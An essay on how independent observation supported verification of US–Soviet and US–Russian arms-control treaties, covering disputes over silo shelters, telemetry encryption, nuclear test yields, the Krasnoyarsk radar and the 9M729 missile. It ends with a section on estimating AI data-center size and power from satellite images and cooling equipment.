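Early in 1977 American intelligence saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, where workers were converting the launcher. If the United States could not see the silo during the conversion, it could not check compliance with the rule on silo dimensions, because it could not tell whether the Soviet Union was making the silo bigger. American negotiators first raised the net in the SALT II talks, as part of a wider discussion of concealment, and then argued that it could impede verification of the Interim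 Agreement. The Soviet side answered that the agreement's provisions did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net.

The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the United States. Since 1962 American crews had put up shelters over Minuteman ICBM silos to protect construction and modernisation work from the weather. Until 1972 these shelters measured either 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, a year after SALT I, the United States switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

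The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather and that using them was consistent with the agreement. The reply had some force, because the treaty banned only deliberate concealment, and sheltering workers from winter on the northern plains is ordinary. But after the agreement took effect, the shelters grew to nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones, so it would have been hard to defend them as a practice already current in 1972.

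In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. They were still about twice as large as the biggest it had used before 1973. The Soviet Union said that they continued to obstruct its view. The United States answered that it had always complied and saw no need to do more.

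SALT II changed the American position. The treaty would set a separate ceiling of 1,320 for ballistic missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website. The Minuteman III was such a missile and the older Minuteman II was not, so the Soviet Union needed to tell their silos apart. In November 1978 its negotiators complained that the shelters made this harder. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and a common understanding in SALT II barred both countries from covering ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification.

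The United States had objected to the Soviet net because of its effect on verification, but defended its own shelters by citing their purpose. Article V gave some support to both arguments. Neither government admitted a breach, but both removed their covers. SALT II then added "unintended impeding of verification" to the matters the SCC was to consider. This gave the parties a way to discuss a cover that blocked the view even though it had been put up for innocent reasons.

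Two later treaties, START in 1991 and New START in 2010, banned concealment at test ranges, including anything that hid the association between a missile and its launcher during testing. But they exempted concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas, and they explicitly allowed environmental shelters, the sort that had caused years of argument in the 1970s. This was probably because inspectors could visit the bases by then, so the two countries had less need for an unobstructed view from space.

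### Telemetry

A missile rarely survives a test flight intact enough to study, so to find faults its engineers rely on telemetry, the readings it radios to the ground. A foreign listening post that receives the same signals can learn a good deal about the missile.

According to the Congressional Research Service, telemetry shows a missile's launch weight, how long its fuel burned and how long it accelerated. It also shows the throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, the guidance system and the other equipment at the front end. A missile with more throw-weight can carry bigger warheads or more of them. Telemetry also shows how many times the missile manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle, the part that would hold a warhead in wartime.

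A simplified example shows how such an inference can work. An accelerometer on board a rocket measures the engine's thrust divided by the rocket's mass, if one ignores air resistance. Suppose the thrust stays constant for 60 seconds while the reading doubles from 20 to 40 metres per second squared. The rocket must have lost half its mass. If another channel shows that the engine burned 500 kilograms of fuel a second, then

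fuel burned = 60 × 500 = 30,000 kilograms,

so the rocket had a mass of 60,000 kilograms at the start of the burn and 30,000 at the end. The same reasoning about the last stage gives an estimate of the throw-weight. A real analysis is much messier, because thrust varies and nobody labels the channels for the listener.

If the testing country encrypts the readings, foreign radar can still follow the missile's path, but other countries can no longer read the measurements taken inside the missile. This mattered little for verifying the Interim Agreement's limits on launchers. The State Department said in 1979 that encoding telemetry would breach that agreement only if it impeded verification, and that the United States did not consider Soviet encoding to have done so. Telemetry became far more important under SALT II, which restricted the characteristics of missiles as well as their numbers.

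The SALT II negotiators banned the deliberate denial of telemetry whenever it would impede verification, but they did not specify which readings verification required. The Congressional Research Service points out that, in practice, the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt.

Graybeal defended this vagueness as clever, because writing down which channels the United States needed would have revealed to the Soviet Union which signals American intelligence could receive and understand. He also argued that a precise rule encourages the other side to design around it, while a general one leaves more room to challenge its later actions. The drafters of SALT I had followed the same reasoning when they avoided defining testing "in an ABM mode" numerically.

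His argument has a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. The vague wording kept the treaty text from revealing which telemetry the United States needed, but the American commissioner still had to protect that secret in Geneva. If the Soviet Union encrypted a channel that the United States needed, the commissioner would have to complain, and a useful complaint would have to indicate what was missing. Graybeal warned the senators that discussing telemetry at the SCC would be among the most sensitive and dangerous parts of the work under SALT II, because one disclosure could lead to another.

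START's negotiators dealt with this by requiring a country that tested an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. The treaty banned encryption, jamming, sending the signal in a beam too narrow for foreign receivers to pick up, and storing the data in a capsule for later recovery. The parties allowed narrow exceptions for missiles outside the treaty and for those that could not record and broadcast data. Because the ban was nearly complete, neither government had to reveal which channels it cared about. On this point START arguably protected sources and methods better than Graybeal's deliberate vagueness had.

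The two countries also agreed to give each other tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them. They used these to check compliance with limits on throw-weight and to decide how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile. The Congressional Research Service reports that most analysts think the exchange also gave each side a better understanding of the other's missiles, which may have discouraged worst-case guesses. But tapes supplied by the country that made them were not independent observation in the 1972 sense, and interception had become partly a way to check them.

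New START required the parties to share much less telemetry. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, and Russian negotiators objected that sharing all telemetry would be unequal. In early 2010 the two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, with no general ban on encryption. Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty. New START did not limit throw-weight or use flight tests to determine how many warheads a missile counted for. The two sides kept the exchange mainly for transparency.

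### After the expiry of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the treaty expired before the United States had replied. Even if the United States had accepted, the offer might not have preserved the ban on interfering with NTM, because it covered only the numerical limits.

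That ban therefore lapsed with the rest of the treaty, as CSIS's *A New Era*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out. Most of the earlier agreements that contained similar protection had already gone. Krepon drew up a list of them in 2010, and the position has worsened since:

| Agreement | What became of its protection for NTM |
|---|---|
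| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended with the US withdrawal in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Renews every five years unless a party gives notice |
| SALT II (1979) | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ended with the US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| START (1991) | Expired in 2009 |
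| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Expired in 2026 |

The exception that may still matter is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It entered into force in December 1990 and, unless either party gave notice to end it, last renewed automatically in December 2025. The treaty bans interference with NTM that check compliance with it. This arguably protects any satellite that observes a test site, whatever else it photographs, but a government that wanted to jam a satellite over a missile field could argue the opposite. An AI agreement could not safely rely on this protection and would need its own clause.

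Even without a specific ban, shooting down a satellite could violate the general prohibition on the use of force. Jamming a satellite or dazzling its cameras is harder to fit under that prohibition, and the arms control clauses had been most useful against this sort of conduct.

Both countries now have more reason to care about their satellites. *After New START* (2026) notes that without inspections or data exchanges, the United States must rely mainly on NTM to assess Russian nuclear forces. The United States says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) explains that the promise of non-interference had given each government some confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. It warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind now, analysts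 may be quicker to suspect the beginning of an attack.

The Council on Foreign Relations lists a renewed promise of non-interference among the American priorities for new talks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would include a similar promise, keep New START's limits, and replace visits by inspectors with remote observation. The two governments would resume their data exchanges and expose weapons so that satellites could check them.

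## When did independent observation fail to settle a dispute?

The early record of the SCC suggests that a government that can see what the other side is doing can usually resolve its doubts. Later disputes went less well. An argument over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia lasted six years, a dispute over a cruise missile ended with the collapse of the INF Treaty, and the American charge that Soviet nuclear tests were too large rested on estimates that were probably wrong. Even in the 1970s, the commission could do little about the SS-19 missile, although both sides knew the facts.

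### The SS-19 and a limit that did not exist

The SS-19 was considerably larger than the SS-11 it replaced, and American intelligence could easily see this. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy".

On 26 May 1972, the last day of the negotiations, the American delegation therefore read out its own definition. The United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. Perry later put the American threshold at a 30 percent increase in volume, though the published statement contains no figure.

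The Soviet Union had accepted a limit of 15 percent on increases in the dimensions of its silos, and by Perry's account it kept to this. But such a limit leaves plenty of room. If a cylindrical silo grows by 15 percent in both diameter and depth, its volume grows by a factor of

1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52,

or about half. Designers may also find ways to fit a bigger missile into the same hole.

The United States raised the SS-19 at the SCC in early 1975 without alleging a breach. The State Department later said the purpose was to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered to Washington. Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee that March that the missile violated the American interpretation of an American statement, but added, "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets." The commission then set the subject aside because the SALT II negotiators were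 already dealing with it. They eventually distinguished light from heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight.

The SS-19 caused more trouble in Washington than in Geneva. In explaining SALT I, some officials had suggested to Congress that the unilateral statement would limit missile sizes. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when he later went to Congress about the SS-19, he heard the complaint that it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if not technically. He thought the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter mattered to the Soviet Union.

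More precise satellite measurements of the missile would not have settled the dispute, because the Soviet Union had refused to accept the limit itself.

### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set an exact limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that verification had little to do with the choice of number. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of these levels.

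Seismic monitoring could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion and tell it from an earthquake. The conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* describes the remaining task, estimating the yield, as "remarkably contentious".

The method starts with P waves, the pressure waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a distant station first. Seismologists measure the largest peak-to-peak movement of the ground in the first few seconds, A, and the duration of one cycle of the wave, T. The magnitude is

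magnitude = log(A/T) + C,

where C corrects for the effect of distance. Because the scale is logarithmic, a wave ten times as large adds one unit. Seismologists average the results from many stations and then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias.

American analysts had derived their formula from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values of a and b secret. The upper mantle under both places is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The mantle under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less, so an explosion there produces larger waves at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. The last term in the formula, the bias, corrects for this difference.

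An analyst who leaves out the bias multiplies the true yield by 10 to the power (bias ÷ b). Suppose b is 0.8, which is a realistic value, and the bias is 0.24. Then

10^(0.24 ÷ 0.8) = 10^0.3 ≈ 2,

and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 300. American scientists had had fair warning of this. In 1965 the United States set off an explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula put it at 300.

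Critics of the treaty saw the correction as a way of explaining violations away. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of introducing it in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. It said that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly complied, and that within a year the Soviet Union was testing at levels that again appeared to be about twice the limit. LONGSHOT had shown the need for a correction nine years before the treaty existed, which rebuts part of this criticism. The size of the correction was harder to defend, because the United States had no Soviet explosions of known yield to calibrate it with.

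The negotiators had foreseen this difficulty and agreed that, once both countries ratified the treaty, each would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct test area. But Carter preferred a complete test ban and withdrew the treaty from the Senate. The Reagan administration, which opposed further limits on testing, demanded better verification before ratification. Some senators also hesitated because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and the delay held up the data that would have improved the measurements. The two countries exchanged the data only in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

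Meanwhile, the Reagan administration formally charged in a December 1985 report that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty, as quoted in Schneider (2026), *The INF Treaty and New START*. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such charges on a failure to account properly for the geology of the two test sites.

Random error also made the estimates hard to interpret. If a country explodes twenty devices of exactly 150 kilotons, about ten of the estimates will come out above that limit, even if analysts correct exactly for the bias. Analysts therefore have to judge whether the whole set of estimates is consistent with compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that the Soviet estimates were. Van der Vink and Paine later reported that a few Soviet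 tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons after the best available correction, but that all of them fell within the scatter expected from a country observing the limit.

These two findings are not fully independent, because van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. His article with Paine also openly favours tighter limits on testing. Still, the Office's study drew on a broad panel of advisers that included Colby and McCrory, both formerly of the CIA, though it did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. The finding is also modest, because estimates consistent with compliance cannot rule out an occasional test somewhat above the limit. The treaty made some allowance for this in the so-called "whoops" clause, which excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

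The military stakes were modest too. The limit took effect only in 1976, so until then both countries could test the larger warheads they wanted for their next generation of missiles. American planners assumed the Soviet Union had done so, as the United States had.

Sceptics had reason to want better measurements even if the charge was wrong. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* concluded that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification. The US government favoured CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave through the rock close to the explosion and so requires access to the test site. In 1988 the two countries tried both approaches on a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They then agreed on new verification procedures, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

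Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay on opponents of a test ban, who they say presented ordinary uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismology. That plausibly explains why the dispute lasted so long, but the bias was a real source of error and would have misled analysts with no political motive. Correcting it required information from the Soviet Union, which no number of foreign seismic stations could fully replace.

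### Preparations that satellites might miss

In the yield dispute, the instruments at least recorded every large explosion. Perry's *Breakout Warning* dealt with the possibility that American satellites would record nothing alarming until it was too late. He used "breakout" to mean a deployment of weapons designed to change the strategic balance significantly, possibly after years of concealed preparation.

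A new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, but much of the work was not visible to satellites. Perry thought only intercepted communications, defectors or spies were likely to give early warning of development, production or crew training. Flight tests were harder to hide, though analysts could misread them. Cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs would need no silos, so there might be none of the earthworks that had revealed earlier missiles. Perry also pointed out that the Soviet Union could turn the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the SALT limits, into an ICBM by adding a third stage.

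This weakens the Mershon Center's optimistic arithmetic, which gave the United States an even chance of noticing each of four stages in a weapon's life. If satellites are likely to miss development and production, only testing and deployment remain. The chance of missing both is then

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

against the original 0.06. Other kinds of intelligence would bring it down again, but late warning might be of limited use. Perry regarded as a candidate for breakout any weapon that the Soviet Union could deploy in nine months or less after preparing it secretly.

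He expected American satellites to catch the last stages of a breakout if nobody interfered with them and the weapon was recognisable as a strategic threat. He was not confident that both conditions would hold, so he thought the United States might have to ask again for the on-site inspections it had given up to get SALT I.

Perry was describing what the Soviet Union could do, and he conceded that an attempt might seem unlikely. He also held the satellites to a higher standard than the treaties required. In findings filed with Perry's report, his RAND colleague William Harris urged the arms control agency to separate verification, which meant checking compliance with particular terms, from breakout warning, which meant watching the overall strategic balance. Harris argued that treating them as one task led to unattainable demands for perfect verification.

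Harris thought that a government planning a breakout would do best to exploit ambiguous rules, since it could then defend each step as legal if somebody noticed. He also reported that Soviet crews had done some construction only at night, with the lights out, when American satellites could see little. SALT I allowed this to continue because it was already Soviet practice in 1972.

A commission cannot discuss what nobody has noticed. It might deal with the ambiguous steps that worried Harris, but only if someone asked about them before the other side had built much that it would be reluctant to give up.

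### The 9M729 and the evidence that stayed secret

In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, the United States apparently had good evidence but would not show it. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and after that the two countries had only their NTM to check compliance. The treaty did not restrict missiles for ships and aircraft, and it allowed a party to test those from a fixed launcher on land.

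The American case, as Podvig and Woolf describe it, depended on two sets of flight tests. In the first, Russia fired a missile from a fixed launcher to a range the treaty banned for ground-launched weapons. In the second, it tested the 9M729 over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, the kind it later deployed with the missile. If both sets of tests used the same type of missile, the deployment was illegal. Russia apparently maintained that the long flights used a different one.

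Radar could have tracked all of these flights without showing whether the missiles were the same. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States by all indications had convincing evidence that they were. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but never with Russia or the public. It most likely withheld the evidence to protect its sources and methods.

The United States was also slow to say what it objected to. It first raised the matter with Russia in diplomatic meetings in 2013. President Obama wrote to President Putin in 2014, and the State Department made the charge public the same year. But the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty created for such disputes, did not formally meet about it until late 2016. The US government identified the missile as the 9M729 a year later and publicly explained how it violated the treaty only in November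 2018. It declared Russia in material breach the following month, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

Outsiders had to guess the missile's identity. In February 2014 Schneider, a prominent critic of Russia's compliance record, concluded from Russian press reports and photographs that it was "almost certainly the R-500". The government eventually gave a different designation.

American officials said they had given Russia "more than enough information" to identify the missile. Podvig and Woolf agree that Russia almost certainly knew which missile the officials meant. But Russia could still point out that the United States had produced no evidence, and claim not to know what would satisfy the Americans.

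Secrecy had done no such harm in 1975, when the United States raised the issue of the SA-5 radar without revealing its source. This worked at least partly because the Soviet Union could end the matter by switching off a radar, without admitting anything. The Obama administration apparently required Russia to admit a violation, even an inadvertent one, and commit to correcting it. A government that has to admit a violation has much more reason to demand the evidence first.

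More openness might not have saved the treaty. Schneider recalls that Sergei Ivanov, then Russia's defence minister, called it a Cold War relic in 2007. In June 2013, by then Putin's chief of staff, Ivanov said that Russia's observance of the treaty could not "last endlessly". The Trump administration was also sceptical of the treaty. Russia had complaints that the United States failed to allay, including that American missile defence sites on land used a launcher which could fire cruise missiles from ships. Even so, the secrecy made it impossible to find out whether a technical solution existed, because the parties could hardly design an inspection or exhibition of the missile to settle a point they had never properly discussed.

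### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Krasnoyarsk dispute had few of these difficulties. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A radar in that position can give warning of an attack, but it cannot follow missiles as they fly over the country and guide interceptors towards them. Large radars also take longer to build than the other parts of a nationwide missile defence, so limits on them gave each side early notice if the other began to build one.

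In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. These figures come from *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the American delegation's instructions for the 1988 treaty review, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

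The United States raised the issue of the radar at the SCC in 1983. The Soviet Union did not dispute the radar's location but said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also suggested a definition of the country's periphery that would have included Krasnoyarsk. American experts answered that the tilt of the radar's face suited it to watching the horizon, as an early-warning radar must. It would rarely have satellites in view, and it could not observe spacecraft launching from or landing at the Soviet ranges then in use. But it filled a large gap in the Soviet early-warning network.

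The rule about location made the American case much easier. According to the same instructions to the delegation, comparing the physical features of radars, as observed by NTM, led to "only ambiguous conclusions" about which were for missile defence and which for early warning. At Krasnoyarsk the United States could make its case without settling that question, by showing that the radar was in the wrong place and that the space-tracking explanation was false.

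In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the site. They said the radar's position and orientation conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted its value for tracking objects in space. They also largely agreed that it was unsuitable for running a missile defence. According to Podvig and Woolf, who cite an interview with a Russian representative at the SCC, the Soviet side eventually had to concede in the SCC that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space.

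Evidence alone had not settled the dispute by then, because both governments had political reasons to keep it going. Washington made its accusation public soon after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. A Soviet violation gave the administration an answer to its critics. The Soviet Union, which had chosen the site for convenience, responded by charging that new American radars in Greenland and Britain also broke the treaty. Podvig and Woolf think this charge had some technical merit, but it gained the Soviet Union nothing.

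By 1988 the United States had lost interest in technical discussion. Its delegation had orders to avoid it and to ask the Soviet side only about correcting violations. The delegates were to reject any trade involving the radars in Greenland and Britain, and to say that a halt in construction would not be enough and that no START agreement was possible while the Soviet radar existed. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the radar's buildings and blow up their foundations.

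Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcome largely to this link with START. Nuclear disarmament was central to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's programme, and American officials reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve a new treaty while the dispute continued. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush, promising that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar.

The radar was of little use for missile defence, so the United States could safely wait. It had no need to take military countermeasures and never withdrew from the treaty over the violation. A six-year argument about a weapon that threatened American forces would have been far more dangerous.

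Even a visit could leave the legal question unresolved. In December 1987, American officials went to an electronics plant near Gomel, in what is now Belarus, where the Soviet Union had moved two ABM radars from a test range. The equipment was not operating. The United States still called it a violation because workers had built a support base for one of the radars, which it took to mean that deployment had begun.

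### A red box for the RS-24

Two decades later, the United States had at least as good a reason to complain about a new Russian missile but chose not to. In the early 2000s, Russia's old multiple-warhead ICBMs were wearing out, and the only ICBM in production, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead, so Russia faced a steep fall in the number of warheads it could deliver. In 2007, it tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

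START prohibited a party from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. To prevent evasion, it required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, but the RS-24 was essentially the existing Topol-M. Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed.

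The United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue the matter. Instead, the two sides used the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to make the missile formally legal. A new type was supposed to have observable differences related to its function. The RS-24 had none, so the two sides agreed that Russia would mark the missile's launcher with paint or in some similar way and attach a removable red section to the front of the missile's canister.

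The marker let inspectors tell the two missiles apart, which they needed to do to keep count, but it did not limit the number of warheads. The commission found a practical answer to the monitoring problem after the two governments decided not to have a legal dispute.

### Evidence and political will

Podvig and Woolf conclude that handling compliance is largely a matter of political choice, and that the most important factor is how committed the parties are to arms control. Their cases strongly support this. The United States spent six years demanding the destruction of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had little military value, but helped find a legal basis for a missile that could carry hundreds of additional warheads. It understood the facts well enough in both cases. The timing at Krasnoyarsk also supports their conclusion, because the radar's location was as clear in 1983 as in 1989, while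 Soviet interest in a new treaty had grown a great deal.

But Podvig and Woolf also write that the evidence at Krasnoyarsk was strong enough to bring the Soviet Union to admit a violation. The evidence made it progressively harder for the Soviet Union to offer anything less. It had already claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, argued for a different definition of the periphery, made a countercharge and offered to stop building. If the United States had been unable to prove where the radar stood, Gorbachev could probably have secured the START negotiations with a smaller concession. The evidence therefore helps to explain why he gave up the whole radar, although political interest explains when he did so.

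In the yield dispute, better relations in the late 1980s allowed the two sides to exchange data and measure explosions on site, which produced the missing evidence. The 9M729 dispute took place as relations were deteriorating, and the evidence stayed secret. Since good evidence and good relations tended to go together, a handful of cases cannot show how much each contributed to settling a dispute. Podvig and Woolf discuss only three cases, all about Soviet or Russian conduct, and say they chose them as illustrations.

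Schneider judges the same history more harshly. He thinks Moscow has disregarded its commitments whenever they conflicted with its nuclear plans, and that American administrations have too often declined to act on what they knew. The long delay over the 9M729 partly supports his view. But he also repeats the 1985 charge about nuclear tests without mentioning the geological bias, and that charge is weak support for an argument about ignored evidence.

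Another possible explanation, which depends less on observation or goodwill, is that the SCC had a fairly easy task in the 1970s because neither side had much to gain by cheating. Podvig and Woolf note that several of the treaties did little more than confirm what the two countries would have built anyway. Before the ABM Treaty, for instance, the Senate had nearly cut off funds for missile defence, and the Soviet Union had scaled back its own programme. Graybeal likewise told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he did not believe the Soviet Union would sign an agreement that it would have to break to reach its military goals.

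The INF Treaty was more demanding, since it required both countries to give up an entire class of missiles permanently. By 2007 senior Russian officials were openly saying they wanted such missiles back. Because Russia had so much to gain from a violation, independent observation mattered more than it had in the 1970s. But the inspections had ended, and the United States shared its best evidence only with its allies.

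## What do satellite images and power use reveal about an AI data center?

Commercial satellite images can show that a large data center exists, when its owner built it and roughly how much electricity its computers could draw. Estimating how many chips it holds takes further steps, the last of which relies on information that no image contains. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes every step in its *Methodology*. It uses images that anyone can buy, together with building permits and company statements, so its estimates give a rough minimum for what an intelligence agency could learn about the same sites.

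### Finding a site and watching it grow

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, but three kinds of equipment usually distinguish it. Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators form long rows next to the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These rules are based mostly on American sites, and in China and the Gulf the substation may be indoors.

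The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free and frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground. They show when builders clear the land and put on a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars.

Analysts seldom discover a site from images alone. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or somebody else's database. For example, its staff read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A search sometimes turns up other sites too. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, the staff found two more data centers, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

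As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the database focuses on large, recent and mostly American sites. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could identify even a very large data center without knowing roughly where to look, since the building may look too generic.

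Once analysts know where a data center is, they can use satellite images to check what its developer says about construction. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and said that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supports this. A sharper image from May, five months earlier, shows two fenced construction yards.

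On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, though this alone leaves a little doubt because it was taken 18 days before the announcement. Images from 28 May and 10 June leave much less doubt, because they show the foundations still under way. The metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised in October 2024 to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

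Aerial photographs showed that Elon Musk's company xAI had more gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, than its permit allowed. The company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 there were 35 on the site. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists says the turbines could also have been counted from satellite images, but the photographs that revealed all 35 were taken from a plane on a specially commissioned flight. A similar American flight over a Chinese data center could cause a diplomatic incident, as the U-2 spy plane did when it was shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960.

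The Memphis study also tried to estimate power from the size of a substation. The local utility had published a satellite image that labelled a planned substation as 150 megawatts. Later images showed another of about the same size, so the analyst inferred another 150 megawatts, which the utility's announcement confirmed. The inference relied on the utility's label, because size alone is a weak guide to capacity. A substation may also serve neighbouring sites, and a site with its own turbines can use more power than the grid delivers.

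### From cooling equipment to electrical power

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. The equipment therefore gives a better estimate of the computers' power than the size of the building does. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. It then calculates

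IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead factor is slightly more than one because lights and power supplies also give off heat. To get the whole facility's power, the analysts multiply IT power by another factor, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. An overhead image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from this the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's conventions, every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the capacity is

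144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and it describes the model's estimates as near-perfect in both.

This is impressive, but it tests only the first step. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 megawatts. If the 210 megawatts of cooling served computers running at full load, the formula would give at least 175 megawatts. So the analysts must have allowed for a lot of spare cooling or relied on other evidence. Google may well install extra capacity for hot days and breakdowns. The towers show how much heat a building could shed, which may be far more than its computers produce.

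For IT power itself, the stated errors are larger. Judging by product specifications, true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that big in practice. Where it could compare the model's results with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 70 and 140 megawatts. The errors were larger at first, and the analysts tuned the model partly on the same reference figures, so it may be less accurate on new sites.

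Several independent sources can narrow the range. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some were based on direct reports of the site's power, which a foreign government could not count on having for a secretive site. For Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 megawatts, Epoch's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

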